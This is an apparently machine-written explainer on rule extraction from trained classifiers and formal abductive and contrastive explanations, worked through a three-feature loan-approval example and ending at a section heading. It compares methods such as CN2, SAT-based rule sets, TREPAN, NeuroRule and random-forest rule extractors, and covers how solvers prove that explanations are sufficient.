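# Decision rules extracted from trained models and formal explanations of predictions: how they relate and when the rules can be trusted

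## What are decision rules and formal explanations?

A decision rule is an if-then statement that assigns a class to every input meeting its conditions, such as "if income is high and debt is low, approve the loan". Rule learning derives such rules from labelled examples, while rule extraction derives them from a trained model. A formal explanation of a single prediction lists some of the input's feature values and comes with a proof that the model would make the same prediction whatever the other values were. An extracted rule and a formal explanation can have exactly the same wording.

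Rule learning is the oldest of these areas, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) traces it to work on decision trees in the 1970s. By the early 1990s, researchers were also extracting rules from trained neural networks. Towell and Shavlik, for example, tested their method on problems from molecular biology in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. Formal explanations are much newer. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) dates the first definition to mid-2018 and an equivalent one, proposed independently, to early 2019.

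### Classifiers and rules

A classifier is a function, written κ, that assigns a class to every input. An input is a list of values, one for each feature, and the feature space F contains all combinations of values, including any that never occur in practice. An instance is an input v together with its class κ(v). Marques-Silva requires that κ is not constant, because there is nothing to explain if every input gets the same class.

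Consider a lender whose classifier looks at three yes/no features (high income, low debt, long credit history) and approves a loan when at least two of them hold. The feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 inputs:

| High income | Low debt | Long history | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | deny |
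| no | yes | no | deny |
| no | no | yes | deny |
| no | no | no | deny |

A literal is a condition on one feature, which can be an equality ("income is high") or, for numeric features, a comparison ("salary is above 50,000"). A rule consists of one or more literals joined by "and", together with a class. It fires on an input that meets all its literals.

Rules usually come in sets. A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each path from the first test to a final answer is a rule. The lender's classifier can be written as a tree that tests income, then debt, and then credit history only if the first two don't settle the answer. Each input follows exactly one path, so two rules from the same tree never apply to the same input.

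An ordered rule list, also called a decision list, classifies each input by the first rule whose condition it meets. The lender's classifier can be written this way: if income is low and debt is high, deny; else if income is high and debt is low, approve; else if the history is long, approve; else deny. The list agrees with the table on all eight inputs. But the third rule is false on its own, because κ denies the applicant who has a long history, low income and high debt. The rule applies only to applicants who don't meet the conditions of the first two rules.

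The rules in a rule set, or decision set, have no order. Siala and colleagues define a rule set as a collection of rules plus a default rule for inputs on which no other rule fires. For the lender, three rules are enough, one approving each pair of favourable features, with "deny" as the default. All three fire on an applicant who has every favourable feature, but they don't conflict because they all approve. When rules for different classes fire on the same input, the rule set needs a way to break the tie.

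### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Coverage is the share of inputs on which a rule fires. Precision is the share of covered inputs to which the classifier assigns the rule's class. The rule "if income is high, approve" fires on four of the eight inputs, so its coverage is one half. The classifier approves three of the four and denies the applicant with high debt and a short history, so the rule's precision is three quarters. Adding the literal "debt is low" halves the coverage and raises the precision to 1.

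These figures give equal weight to every point of the feature space, so they can differ on a sample of real applicants. If nobody in the sample has high income, high debt and a short history, the one-literal rule also has a precision of 1 on that sample.

Fidelity is measured for the extracted rules as a whole, as the share of tested inputs on which they and the model agree. For example, the rule "if income is high, approve", with "deny" as the default, agrees with a lender's classifier on six of eight inputs, so its fidelity is 75%. The rule "if income is high and debt is low, approve", with the same default, also has a fidelity of 75%. Fidelity does not show that the two rules make different errors. The longer rule approves only applicants whom the classifier also approves, but it misses two of the classifier's approvals. The shorter rule approves an applicant whom the classifier denies.

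Perfect fidelity also doesn't guarantee that each rule is true on its own. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) present an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a rule list, and they claim that the list gives the same prediction as the network on any input. The lender's list above has this property, but its third rule is false on its own.

### Rules about data and rules about a model

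A rule's precision also depends on where the classes come from. The lender has records of which past borrowers repaid and a classifier that approves or denies loans. "If income is high and debt is low, the borrower repays" is a rule about the records, while "If income is high and debt is low, the classifier approves" is a rule about the model. If 20 of the 100 past borrowers with high income and low debt defaulted, the rule about repayment has a precision of 0.8, while the rule about approval is exact. A rule can also fit the records but not the classifier. If every past borrower with a long credit history repaid, "long history, repays" has no exceptions in the records, but "long history, approve" is wrong about the classifier.

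Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this kind of conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, where accuracy means how well the rules generalise to new cases. The conflict arises wherever the model errs. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* explains that changing the rules to match the model on such an input reduces their accuracy, while changing them to match the truth reduces their fidelity. Zhou proposed choosing between the two measures according to the purpose of the rules. Somebody who extracts rules *using* a neural network wants a readable and accurate classifier, with the network only a means to it, and should judge the rules by their accuracy. Somebody who extracts rules *for* a neural network wants to understand the network, including its errors, and should judge them by their fidelity.

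Medicine has examples of both practices. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management* sets out a design in which one model predicts which patients are at high risk and a second, rule-based model supplies the reasons. The rules come from historical patient records, not from the predicting model, so a rule may be true of patients but unrelated to how the first model reached its prediction. In *Prognostication and Risk Factors for Cystic Fibrosis via Automated Machine Learning*, by contrast, a module called the interpreter operates on the trained prognostic model and tries to extract rules that link patient variables to levels of risk. A clinician who wants to know why a model flagged a patient needs rules about the model, as does anyone who wants a formal explanation, because formal explanations are defined in terms of κ rather than outcomes.

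### Abductive explanations

Let v be an instance and X a set of features. The values that v has on X are sufficient for the prediction if the following holds:

> for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set X, meaning that X is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed.

κ approves an applicant with high income, low debt and a long history. If income and debt stay fixed and history varies, κ approves both possible inputs, so the pair is sufficient. Neither feature can be dropped, because fixing income alone allows an applicant whose only favorable feature is high income, and fixing debt alone allows one whose only favorable feature is low debt. κ denies both, so the pair is an abductive explanation. By symmetry, so are the other two pairs, which gives this approval three explanations. An applicant with high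 income, low debt and a *short* history has just one, the pair of income and debt.

A prediction can have several minimal explanations of different sizes, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use a toy classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. The classifier admits a student who has all four, and this decision has three explanations: (1) experience and grades, (2) experience, first application and exam, and (3) first application, exam and grades. None of the three contains another, so all are minimal. The number of explanations can grow quickly. For a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes, Shih and colleagues found 30 explanations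 of a single prediction, and even the shortest fixed nine votes.

The same object has several names in the literature. Shih and colleagues called it a PI-explanation, after the prime implicant of Boolean logic, which is a conjunction of literals that guarantees a given result but would not if any literal were removed. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed it a sufficient reason. They also pointed out that its literals must be true of the instance, which is not required of prime implicants in general. For the lender, "low debt and long history" is a prime implicant of approval, but it cannot explain a decision about an applicant with a short history. The word "abductive" comes from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the prediction, back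 to hypotheses that would entail it, here the feature values. According to Marques-Silva, "abductive explanation" has become the more widely used term.

An abductive explanation is local in one respect and global in another. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that being a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, and that the explanation is local only because its literals also describe the instance at hand. One computes the explanation for a single applicant, but the formula begins with "for all x in F", so it holds for every other applicant with the same values on X. Darwiche and Hirth conclude that two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same.

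This makes it possible to write the explanation as a rule. *No silver bullet* states the rule explicitly: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c, where the rule must be logically correct and X irreducible. In terms of the measures above, correctness means a precision of exactly 1 over the whole feature space. Shih and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish these explanations from anchors, a popular type of rule-like explanation that only requires the prediction to be highly likely to stay the same, given some distribution over the missing values.

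The definition assumes a complete input. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that sufficient reasons have no meaning for a partly specified instance, since the prediction may depend on how the gaps are filled. For example, if an applicant with high income and high debt leaves the history blank, there is no decision to explain yet.

### Contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this prediction?". Applicants who have been turned down more often want to know why they did not get the other one. For this Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, defined the contrastive explanation. A set of features Y qualifies if it is a minimal set for which this holds:

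> there is an x in F such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

"For all" has become "there is". Some change to the features in Y, with everything else held still, alters the prediction.

If the applicant has all three favourable features, changing one leaves the approval in place, but changing any two leads to a denial. Every pair is therefore both an abductive and a contrastive explanation. The pair of high income and low debt, for example, is enough to guarantee approval if kept, and changing both leads to a denial. If the applicant has a short history instead of a long one, the two kinds of explanation differ. The abductive explanation is income and debt together, while income and debt are each a contrastive explanation on their own.

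Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction determine its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each of them. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. For the applicant with the short history, the contrastive explanations are {income} and {debt}, so a hitting set must contain both features, and the only abductive explanation is {income, debt}.

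An explanation is easy to miss by eye, even in a very small model. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips an item. The tree predicts "skips" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for everything else. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they give "short and new" as the abductive explanation and say that inspecting the tree shows it is the only one. But "short and by a known author" is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "reads" for such an item whether the thread is new or a follow-up, and neither literal can be dropped.

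The term "necessary reason" also has different meanings in different papers. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses it for what corresponds to a contrastive explanation. In Darwiche and Hirth's earlier paper, a decision has a necessary reason only when it has a single sufficient reason, which is then also the necessary reason.

### From an extracted rule to an explanation

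Suppose a rule-extraction program runs on the lender's classifier and prints "if income is high and debt is low, approve". For an applicant with those two values, this rule is an abductive explanation. The program could also have printed "if income is high, approve", which is wrong for one in four of the inputs it covers, or "if income is high, debt is low and the history is long, approve", which is never wrong but includes one unnecessary literal. All three rules have the same form, but with only eight inputs, a reader can tell them apart by checking the table. A model with thirty yes/no features has over a billion inputs, too many to list in a table. What must be true of an extracted rule for it to be an abductive explanation of the model's prediction?

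## How are rules extracted from data and from trained models?

How a program extracts a rule partly determines whether the rule holds for every input it covers. Rule learners compare candidate rules with labelled examples. Most rule extractors do the same, but with labels from a model. A smaller group derives rules from the model's parameters.

### Covering algorithms

A covering algorithm builds a rule set one rule at a time. It finds a rule that fits many examples of one class, removes the examples the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Michalski's AQ algorithm of 1969. AQ takes an example of the target class and looks for a minimal subset of its feature values that no example of another class shares. It repeats this until the rules cover every example of the target class.

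AQ's rules may not cover a single counterexample, which is a problem when some labels are wrong. Clark and Niblett (1989) designed *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* for such noisy data. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which fires on every example.
2. Extend it by one literal in every possible way and score the results by how well they separate the classes.
3. Keep the few best candidates and extend those again until no candidates remain. Remember the best rule that also passes a test of statistical significance.
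4. Add that rule to the list. Its class is the most common class among the examples it covers.
5. Remove the covered examples and go back to step 1. When no rule passes the test, add a default rule and stop.

Clark and Boswell (1991) later changed the score to the Laplace estimate, (c + 1)/(n + k), where n is the number of examples a rule covers, c is how many of them have the rule's class, and k is the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that is right on 20 of 20 examples scores 0.95, and a rule that is right on its only example scores 0.67. They also added a version for unordered rules, which learns rules for each class separately. It removes only the covered examples of that class, so every new rule is still tested against all the counterexamples. If rules for different classes fire on the same input, CN2 adds up the training examples that those rules covered in each class and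 predicts the class with the larger total.

Suppose the unordered version of CN2 is run on the lender's eight inputs to find rules that approve, without the significance test. The rule "income is high" is right on three of the four examples it covers and scores 4/6, or 0.67. Adding "debt is low" makes it right on both of the examples it still covers, which raises the score to 0.75. A third literal lowers the score to 0.67 again, so CN2 keeps the pair. It then removes the two approved applicants the pair covers. If ties go to the shorter rule, the next two rounds produce the other two pairs, completing the three-rule set from the previous section.

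If the data didn't include the applicant with high income, high debt and a short history, "income is high" would be right on all three remaining examples that it covers. It would score 0.8, which beats the pair, and CN2 would output "if income is high, approve". A CN2 rule scores well on the examples that were left when CN2 found it, but it can be wrong on combinations that the examples don't contain. The rule set may also be larger than necessary, because CN2 never revisits a rule it has added.

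### Finding the smallest rule set with a solver

Yu and colleagues replace the greedy search with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They look for the smallest rule set that classifies every training example correctly. Size is the total number of conditions (literals) in the rules, plus one per rule for its class. Earlier work minimised the number of rules first, but Yu and colleagues point out that two rules with 80 conditions each are harder to understand than four rules with 10 each.

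The formula describes a rule set as a row of N positions. Each position holds either a literal or a class, and a class marks the end of a rule. For every training example and every position, a variable records whether the example still meets the literals of the current rule. The main constraints are that an example that meets all the literals of a rule must have that rule's class, and that every example must meet all the literals of at least one rule. The solver tries N = 1, then N = 2, and so on. The first N with a solution is the smallest possible size, because the solver has already proved that no smaller rule set exists.

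In one of their illustrations, with eight examples and five features, the smallest decision set has size 11 and the smallest decision list has size 7. The lender's classifier shows a similar difference. Its smallest decision set without a default rule has size 18, with three rules to approve and three to deny, each with two literals. The decision list in the previous section has size 9. Lists can be shorter because a later rule doesn't need to repeat conditions that the earlier rules have already checked. For the same reason, a later rule can be false on its own.

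Other methods first collect many candidate rules and then search for the best order. Yu and colleagues object that this can miss rules that are useful only in a particular position, since such rules look worthless when the candidates are collected. They also offer a version of their own method that allows some errors on the training data in order to use fewer literals. They report that the resulting decision sets are about as accurate as those of the best heuristic methods, and more concise.

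The solver's guarantee is proven, but only for the training examples. If the applicant with high income, high debt and a short history is missing from the lender's examples, the smallest perfect rule set contains the rule "if income is high, approve". Minimising size makes this outcome more likely because the solver drops any literal that isn't needed to fit the training examples.

### Replacing the labels with a model's predictions

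Any rule learner can extract rules from a model if it is trained on labels that come from that model. For the lender, this means replacing "repaid" and "defaulted" in the records with the classifier's "approve" and "deny". Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) explain in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* that learning from predicted labels rather than true ones can substantially raise the rules' fidelity. An interpretable model that approximates a black box in this way is called a surrogate model. Burkart and Huber (2020) list surrogate models as one of the field's main categories in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*.

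The approach has trouble with models that use thousands of features. Ramon and colleagues describe a model that predicts personal traits from the Facebook pages that people like. The average user liked 170 of the 55,814 pages, so a rule about a single page covers very few people. Imitating such a model can take hundreds of rules. Ramon and colleagues therefore group related features into "metafeatures", such as all pages about machine learning, and learn rules about the groups. Across nine data sets, they found that these rules generally imitated the model better than rules about the original features. But the model doesn't take metafeatures as inputs, so a rule about them is not an abductive explanation as defined in the previous section.

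### Three ways to extract rules from a neural network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed the standard classification of extraction methods for neural networks in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*. *Decompositional* methods use the weights to find rules for individual neurons, then combine these into rules for the whole network. *Pedagogical* methods learn rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. *Eclectic* methods mix the two, for example by using the weights to find which features matter and then querying the network about those features.

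Training a rule learner on a network's predicted labels is a pedagogical method. It can use more examples than the recorded data contains, because the network can classify any input.

### Querying the network

TREPAN makes use of this. Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree that imitates the network:

1. Label the training inputs with the network's predictions and place them all at the root of the tree.
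2. Pick the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. TREPAN estimates this by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. If too few training inputs reach the leaf, generate more. TREPAN draws feature values from distributions estimated from the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf, and the network labels the new inputs.
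4. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the classes. A test can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
5. Stop splitting a leaf when the sample indicates that almost all inputs there get the same class, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

A single test, "at least two of high income, low debt and long history", can represent the lender's classifier. Step 3 can also fill the gap in the records that misled CN2 and the SAT solver. Suppose a tree has reached the branch for high income and high debt, and every recorded applicant in that branch has a long history. A learner with only the records would stop there and approve. TREPAN can generate applicants with short histories, whom the classifier denies, so the leaf needs another split.

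The guarantee is still statistical. TREPAN stops splitting when a sample makes it likely that a leaf is nearly pure, so the model may assign a few inputs in the leaf a different class than the leaf does. The result also depends on how TREPAN draws the sample, because a combination of feature values that is very rare under the estimated distributions may never be drawn.

The more recent *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves its rules. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets and scores each by the share of inputs on which it predicts the network's class. Over 200 generations, it swaps rules between high-scoring sets and makes random changes, such as a new threshold or an additional condition. Each rule has a coefficient. If several rules fire on an input, the rule set adds up the coefficients for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. A rule can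 therefore fire on an input even when the rule set or the network predicts a different class.

Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on three medical data sets. In most of their experiments the network labelled the original inputs. In another, they assumed that the training data was no longer available and had the network label random inputs, with each feature drawn from within its original range. The table gives average accuracy on held-out patients when the network was trained on the middle 80% of the data:

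| Data set | Network | Rules evolved on original inputs | Rules evolved on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.835 |
| Diabetes | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.691 |

Random inputs led to less accurate rules on all three data sets. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that rules evolved on random inputs imitate its behaviour there. This would be an instance of Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because the rules would reproduce the network's errors.

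These figures appear to measure accuracy against the patients' true labels rather than fidelity, since the network itself scores below 1, but they still limit how high fidelity can be. On breast cancer patients with extreme values, who were outside the network's training data, the network's accuracy was 0.759 and the rules' was 0.909, so the two must disagree on at least 15% of these patients. Kodavanti and colleagues count the rules' higher accuracy as an advantage, and it is one for somebody who wants a better classifier, but it also means that the rules are a poor description of how the network treats these patients.

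They also ran a version that rewards rule sets with fewer conditions. For breast cancer, with the same 80% split, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5, and accuracy on held-out patients stayed at 0.947. In the largest case, for diabetes, the number of conditions fell from 197 to 10. Most of the conditions in the longer rule sets therefore contributed little to accuracy on these patients.

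### Reading rules from the weights

The lender's classifier can be written as a single neuron. Each feature is 1 if it is favourable and 0 if not, each has a weight of 1, and the neuron approves the applicant if the sum is greater than 1.5. A decompositional method looks for sets of inputs that push the sum over the threshold whatever the other inputs are. If income and debt are both favourable, the sum is at least 2, even if the history is short. The method can therefore derive the rule "if income is high and debt is low, approve" without testing any applicants. High income alone guarantees a sum of only 1, which is below the threshold.

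For one neuron with yes/no inputs, this argument proves the rule. Larger networks cause two difficulties. The number of input sets to check doubles with each added input, and neurons in the middle of the network can output any value between 0 and 1, while the rules allow only on or off. Towell and Shavlik reduced the number of sets to check by grouping inputs with similar weights and giving each group its average weight. This gives compact rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Averaging the weights and rounding the outputs both introduce errors, so the rules only approximate the network.

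Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, avoids the approximation by restricting which networks one trains. The networks are named after Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The logic defines "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), "x or y" as min(1, x + y), and "not x" as 1 − x. When x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. Each neuron in the network computes

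> output = min(1, max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b))

where the w's are weights and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose every weight is −1, 0 or +1, with p weights equal to +1 and n equal to −1. Then the neuron can be read exactly in two cases:

- If b = 1 − p, the neuron computes the "and" of its inputs, with "not" in front of those that have weight −1.
- If b = n, it computes the "or" of the same terms.

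For example, a neuron with weights of +1 on income and debt and a bias of −1 computes "high income and low debt". If every neuron in a network falls under one of the two cases, their formulas can be combined into one that gives the same output as the network on every input.

A neuron with integer weights is not always a single "and" or "or". For example, a neuron with weights of +1 on all three of the lender's features and a bias of −1 reproduces the lender's classifier on all eight inputs. It is neither an "and" nor an "or", because with three positive weights those need biases of −2 and 0. Leandro's method splits such a neuron into smaller ones and keeps the closest match. One split gives "high income and low debt, or a long history", which wrongly approves the applicant whose only favourable feature is a long history. Leandro measures the match as e raised to the power of minus the average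 error, so 1 means identical. This split is wrong on one of the eight inputs, so its average error is 1/8 and its match is 0.88. A larger network could represent the classifier exactly, with three "and" neurons that feed into one "or" neuron.

It is hard to train a network so that its weights end up as integers. Leandro compared three training methods on six data sets, with ten runs each. Two force integer weights in every run, but their networks usually need the approximate splitting step. The third combines second-order optimisation with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The neurons that do the adding always have two weights of +1, so they can be read exactly if their bias is −1 or 0. This method reached integer weights in all ten runs on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark, but in none on a breast cancer data set.

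Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from a run on MONK-3 and classified 97.2% of the test examples correctly. Average accuracy over the ten runs was 71.4%. An exact formula describes its network perfectly, but the network may be a bad classifier.

Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 features and is 85% accurate on 61 held-out patients. Its neurons seem to meet the conditions for an exact reading as well, although Leandro doesn't count it as exact. The accuracy is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the same training method reaches only 60% on this data set in each of ten runs.

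### Collecting rules from tree ensembles

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. For classification, the forest predicts the class that gets the most votes from its trees. Every path in every tree is a rule, so the forest already contains many candidate rules, and extraction methods collect them and select among them.

However, a path determines the vote of only one tree. Suppose the lender's classifier is the majority vote of a forest of three trees. The first tree approves if income is high, the second if debt is low, and the third if the history is long. The path "if income is high, approve" is always true of the first tree, but the forest denies one of the four applicants it covers, the one with high debt and a short history.

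Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe four methods that produce rules for a forest. Only inTrees takes its paths from the forest itself. In their study, the other three grew new trees on the forest's predictions:

| Method | Source of the paths | How it selects rules | How the rules predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | The forest being explained | Low error first, then high coverage, then few conditions | The first matching rule decides |
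| SIRUS | New trees | Keeps paths that recur in many trees | Weighted sum over all rules |
| Node Harvest | New trees | Finds weights that minimise squared error and keeps rules with a positive weight | Weighted average of the matching rules |
| RuleFit | New trees | Fits a regression that sets many coefficients to zero | Weighted sum of matching rules and single features |

inTrees is a covering algorithm whose candidates come from the forest. It removes redundant conditions from the paths, picks the best rule, sets aside the examples it covers and re-evaluates the remaining rules on the rest. It computes errors from the observed outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that extracting rules from a forest doesn't guarantee that they reproduce its predictions.

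The other three methods output a weighted combination of rules. Each rule contributes only part of a total, so a single rule does not mean "if these conditions hold, the forest predicts this class."

### Comparing extraction methods on random forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods, including the four above, in 11 simulations and on 67 public data sets. Each forest had 500 trees. They ran every simulation 100 times. For each public data set, they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine (tenfold cross-validation). To keep the results comparable, they limited the size of the extracted models where the methods allowed it. They measured how often each extracted model's predictions differed from the forest's, whether it used the same variables as the forest, how many decisions it contained, how well it predicted the true outcomes and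 how long it took to compute.

No method was best on every measure. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, followed by two kinds of decision tree trained on the forest's predictions. inTrees also ranked first for predicting the true classes. On the 28 regression data sets, where the forest predicts a number, SLIM was closest to the forest on 23. SLIM builds a tree with a small linear model in each leaf, so its output is not a set of rules in the usual sense.

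The classification result covers only six of the 12 methods, because limitations in the available software kept the others, including SIRUS and Node Harvest, out of the classification tests. inTrees was therefore compared with five other methods and a reference tree trained on the true outcomes, and RuleFit was the only other method that extracts rules. The ranking also doesn't hold for every problem. In the simulations of recognising one of ten digits, both inTrees and RuleFit agreed poorly with the forest. Because the results are ranks, the method in first place agreed with the forest more than the others did, but not necessarily closely.

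Methods that agreed well with the forest on predictions did not always agree well with it on variables, and the mismatch was common. The most representative tree method, which selects the tree most similar to all the others in the forest, came closest to the forest's use of variables in every classification simulation. However, it needed between 25 and 76 decisions, while most other methods needed fewer than ten, and it included most of the noise variables, which had no effect on the outcome. In a simulation where the class depended on a combination of two variables, RuleFit agreed best with the forest's predictions but used quite different variables. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that high agreement on predictions does not justify treating a method's decisions as those of the forest.

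For example, suppose that the applicants in a sample who have low debt are exactly the ones who have a long history. The rule "if debt is low, approve", with "deny" as the default, then agrees with the lender's classifier on the whole sample, although it ignores two of the three features. Over all eight inputs, its fidelity is 75%.

### What fidelity measures

Researchers usually judge extracted rules by their fidelity, because the rules are supposed to describe the model and fidelity is easy to compute. Computing it requires no true labels and no access to the model's internals, so it works for every method in this section. Andrews and colleagues included fidelity among their criteria for rule quality, alongside accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency between training runs.

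In a decision list, exactly one rule (possibly the default) classifies each input, so the list's fidelity on the tested inputs is the average precision of its rules, weighted by the share of inputs each rule classifies. Rules that classify few inputs therefore hardly affect the score. Suppose a list agrees with the model on 990 of 1,000 applicants, and all ten disagreements come from one rule that classifies 20 of them. Fidelity is 99%, but for the applicants classified by that rule, the list agrees with the model only half the time.

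A rule set can have high fidelity without containing any extracted rules. If a model denies 95% of applicants, a rule set that contains only the default "deny" has a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Testing on past applicants measures how well the rules match the model for similar people, while random inputs also include combinations that rarely or never occur.

Rules that agree with a model on every sampled input can still have exceptions. Suppose a model has 30 yes/no features and its extracted rules agree with it on all of 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the feature space. At 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3.2 million of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs. The bound is much weaker for a single rule. If the rule fired on 20 of the 1,000 inputs and was right every time, it could still, at the same confidence,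 be wrong on up to 14% of the inputs it covers. Anchors estimates each rule's precision separately, but it also relies on samples. Proving that a rule has no exceptions requires reasoning about all the inputs it covers at once, as in the worst-case argument for the lender's single neuron.

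## How are formal explanations computed, and for which models?

To prove that some feature values are sufficient for a prediction, a program has to show that no input with those values gets a different prediction, without listing all the inputs. It usually uses a solver, which decides whether any input satisfies a set of constraints. The constraints describe the model, fix the chosen feature values and require a different prediction. An input that satisfies them all is a counterexample, and the values are sufficient if the solver proves that none exists.

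### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to compute an abductive explanation is to start with all of the input's values, which are always sufficient, and discard the unnecessary ones. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, describe this deletion algorithm for neural networks, but it works for any model that a solver can reason about:

1. Let X contain every feature.
2. Pick a feature i that the algorithm hasn't tried yet. Ask the solver whether the prediction can change if only the other features in X keep their values.
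3. If the prediction can't change, remove i from X. If it can, keep i.
4. Repeat until the algorithm has tried every feature, then output X.

Take the applicant with high income, low debt and a long history, and try the features in that order. With low debt and a long history fixed, κ approves whatever the income is, so the algorithm removes income. It then tries debt. With only the long history fixed, κ denies an applicant with low income and high debt, so debt stays. History stays too, because low debt alone doesn't guarantee approval. The reverse order gives a different explanation:

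| Order | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | Remove income | Keep debt | Keep history | Low debt and long history |
| History, debt, income | Remove history | Keep debt | Keep income | High income and low debt |

Both explanations are correct and minimal. For this applicant, the algorithm always removes the feature it tries first, so whoever sets the order decides which explanation the applicant gets.

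One pass through the features is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm couldn't remove debt when X was larger, it can't remove it later either. An input with n features therefore takes n calls to the solver.

The order in which features are tested can also affect the size of the explanation. In the university admissions example from Shih and colleagues, an algorithm that starts by testing work experience removes it and ends with three features, although two, work experience and good grades, would have been enough.

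### Turning a model into constraints

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, convert a decision tree into a logic circuit. For each leaf that predicts a given class, they join the conditions on its path with "and". They then join the leaves with "or". The tree for the lender's classifier, which tests income, then debt, and then history if necessary, has three leaves that deny. The classifier therefore denies an applicant exactly when this formula is true:

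> (high income and high debt and short history) or (low income and low debt and short history) or (low income and high debt)

If low debt and a long history are fixed, each of the three bracketed parts conflicts with at least one of these values, so κ cannot predict denial. If only the long history is fixed, the third part can still hold, which gives the counterexample with low income and high debt.

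A single tree doesn't need a solver, because a program can check its leaves one at a time. A random forest is harder because a counterexample must reach one leaf in every tree, and the conditions on all those paths must be compatible. Twenty trees with ten leaves each have 10²⁰ combinations of leaves. The forest's encoding combines the formulas for the individual trees with a constraint on how many of them vote for each class.

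Many neural networks use neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints alone can't express this choice, so Queiroz and colleagues add a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with inputs y₁ to yₘ, the encoding is

> w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ + b = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
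>
> if z = 1, then x = 0; if z = 0, then s = 0

where x is the neuron's output. If the weighted sum is 2, then x = 2 and s = 0. If the sum is −1, then x = 0 and s = 1. A problem that consists of linear constraints and includes some variables restricted to whole numbers is a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial solvers for such programs have existed for decades.

The lender's classifier needs only one ReLU neuron, with favourable features again coded as 1 and the others as 0. The network's score for "approve" is the neuron's output, x = ReLU(income + debt + history − 1), and its score for "deny" is always 0.5. The network chooses the class with the higher score. To test whether income and debt are sufficient for approval, we fix both at 1 and look for a solution with x ≤ 0.5. The neuron's equation is then 1 + history = x − s. Since s cannot be negative, x is at least 1, so there is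 no solution and the two features are sufficient. Income alone is not sufficient, because setting the other two features to 0 gives x = 0, which is a denial.

Every ReLU neuron adds a yes/no variable for whether it is active, so a network with 64 such neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers can exclude many combinations at once, but their running time still tends to grow steeply with network size.

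### Abductive explanations as hitting sets

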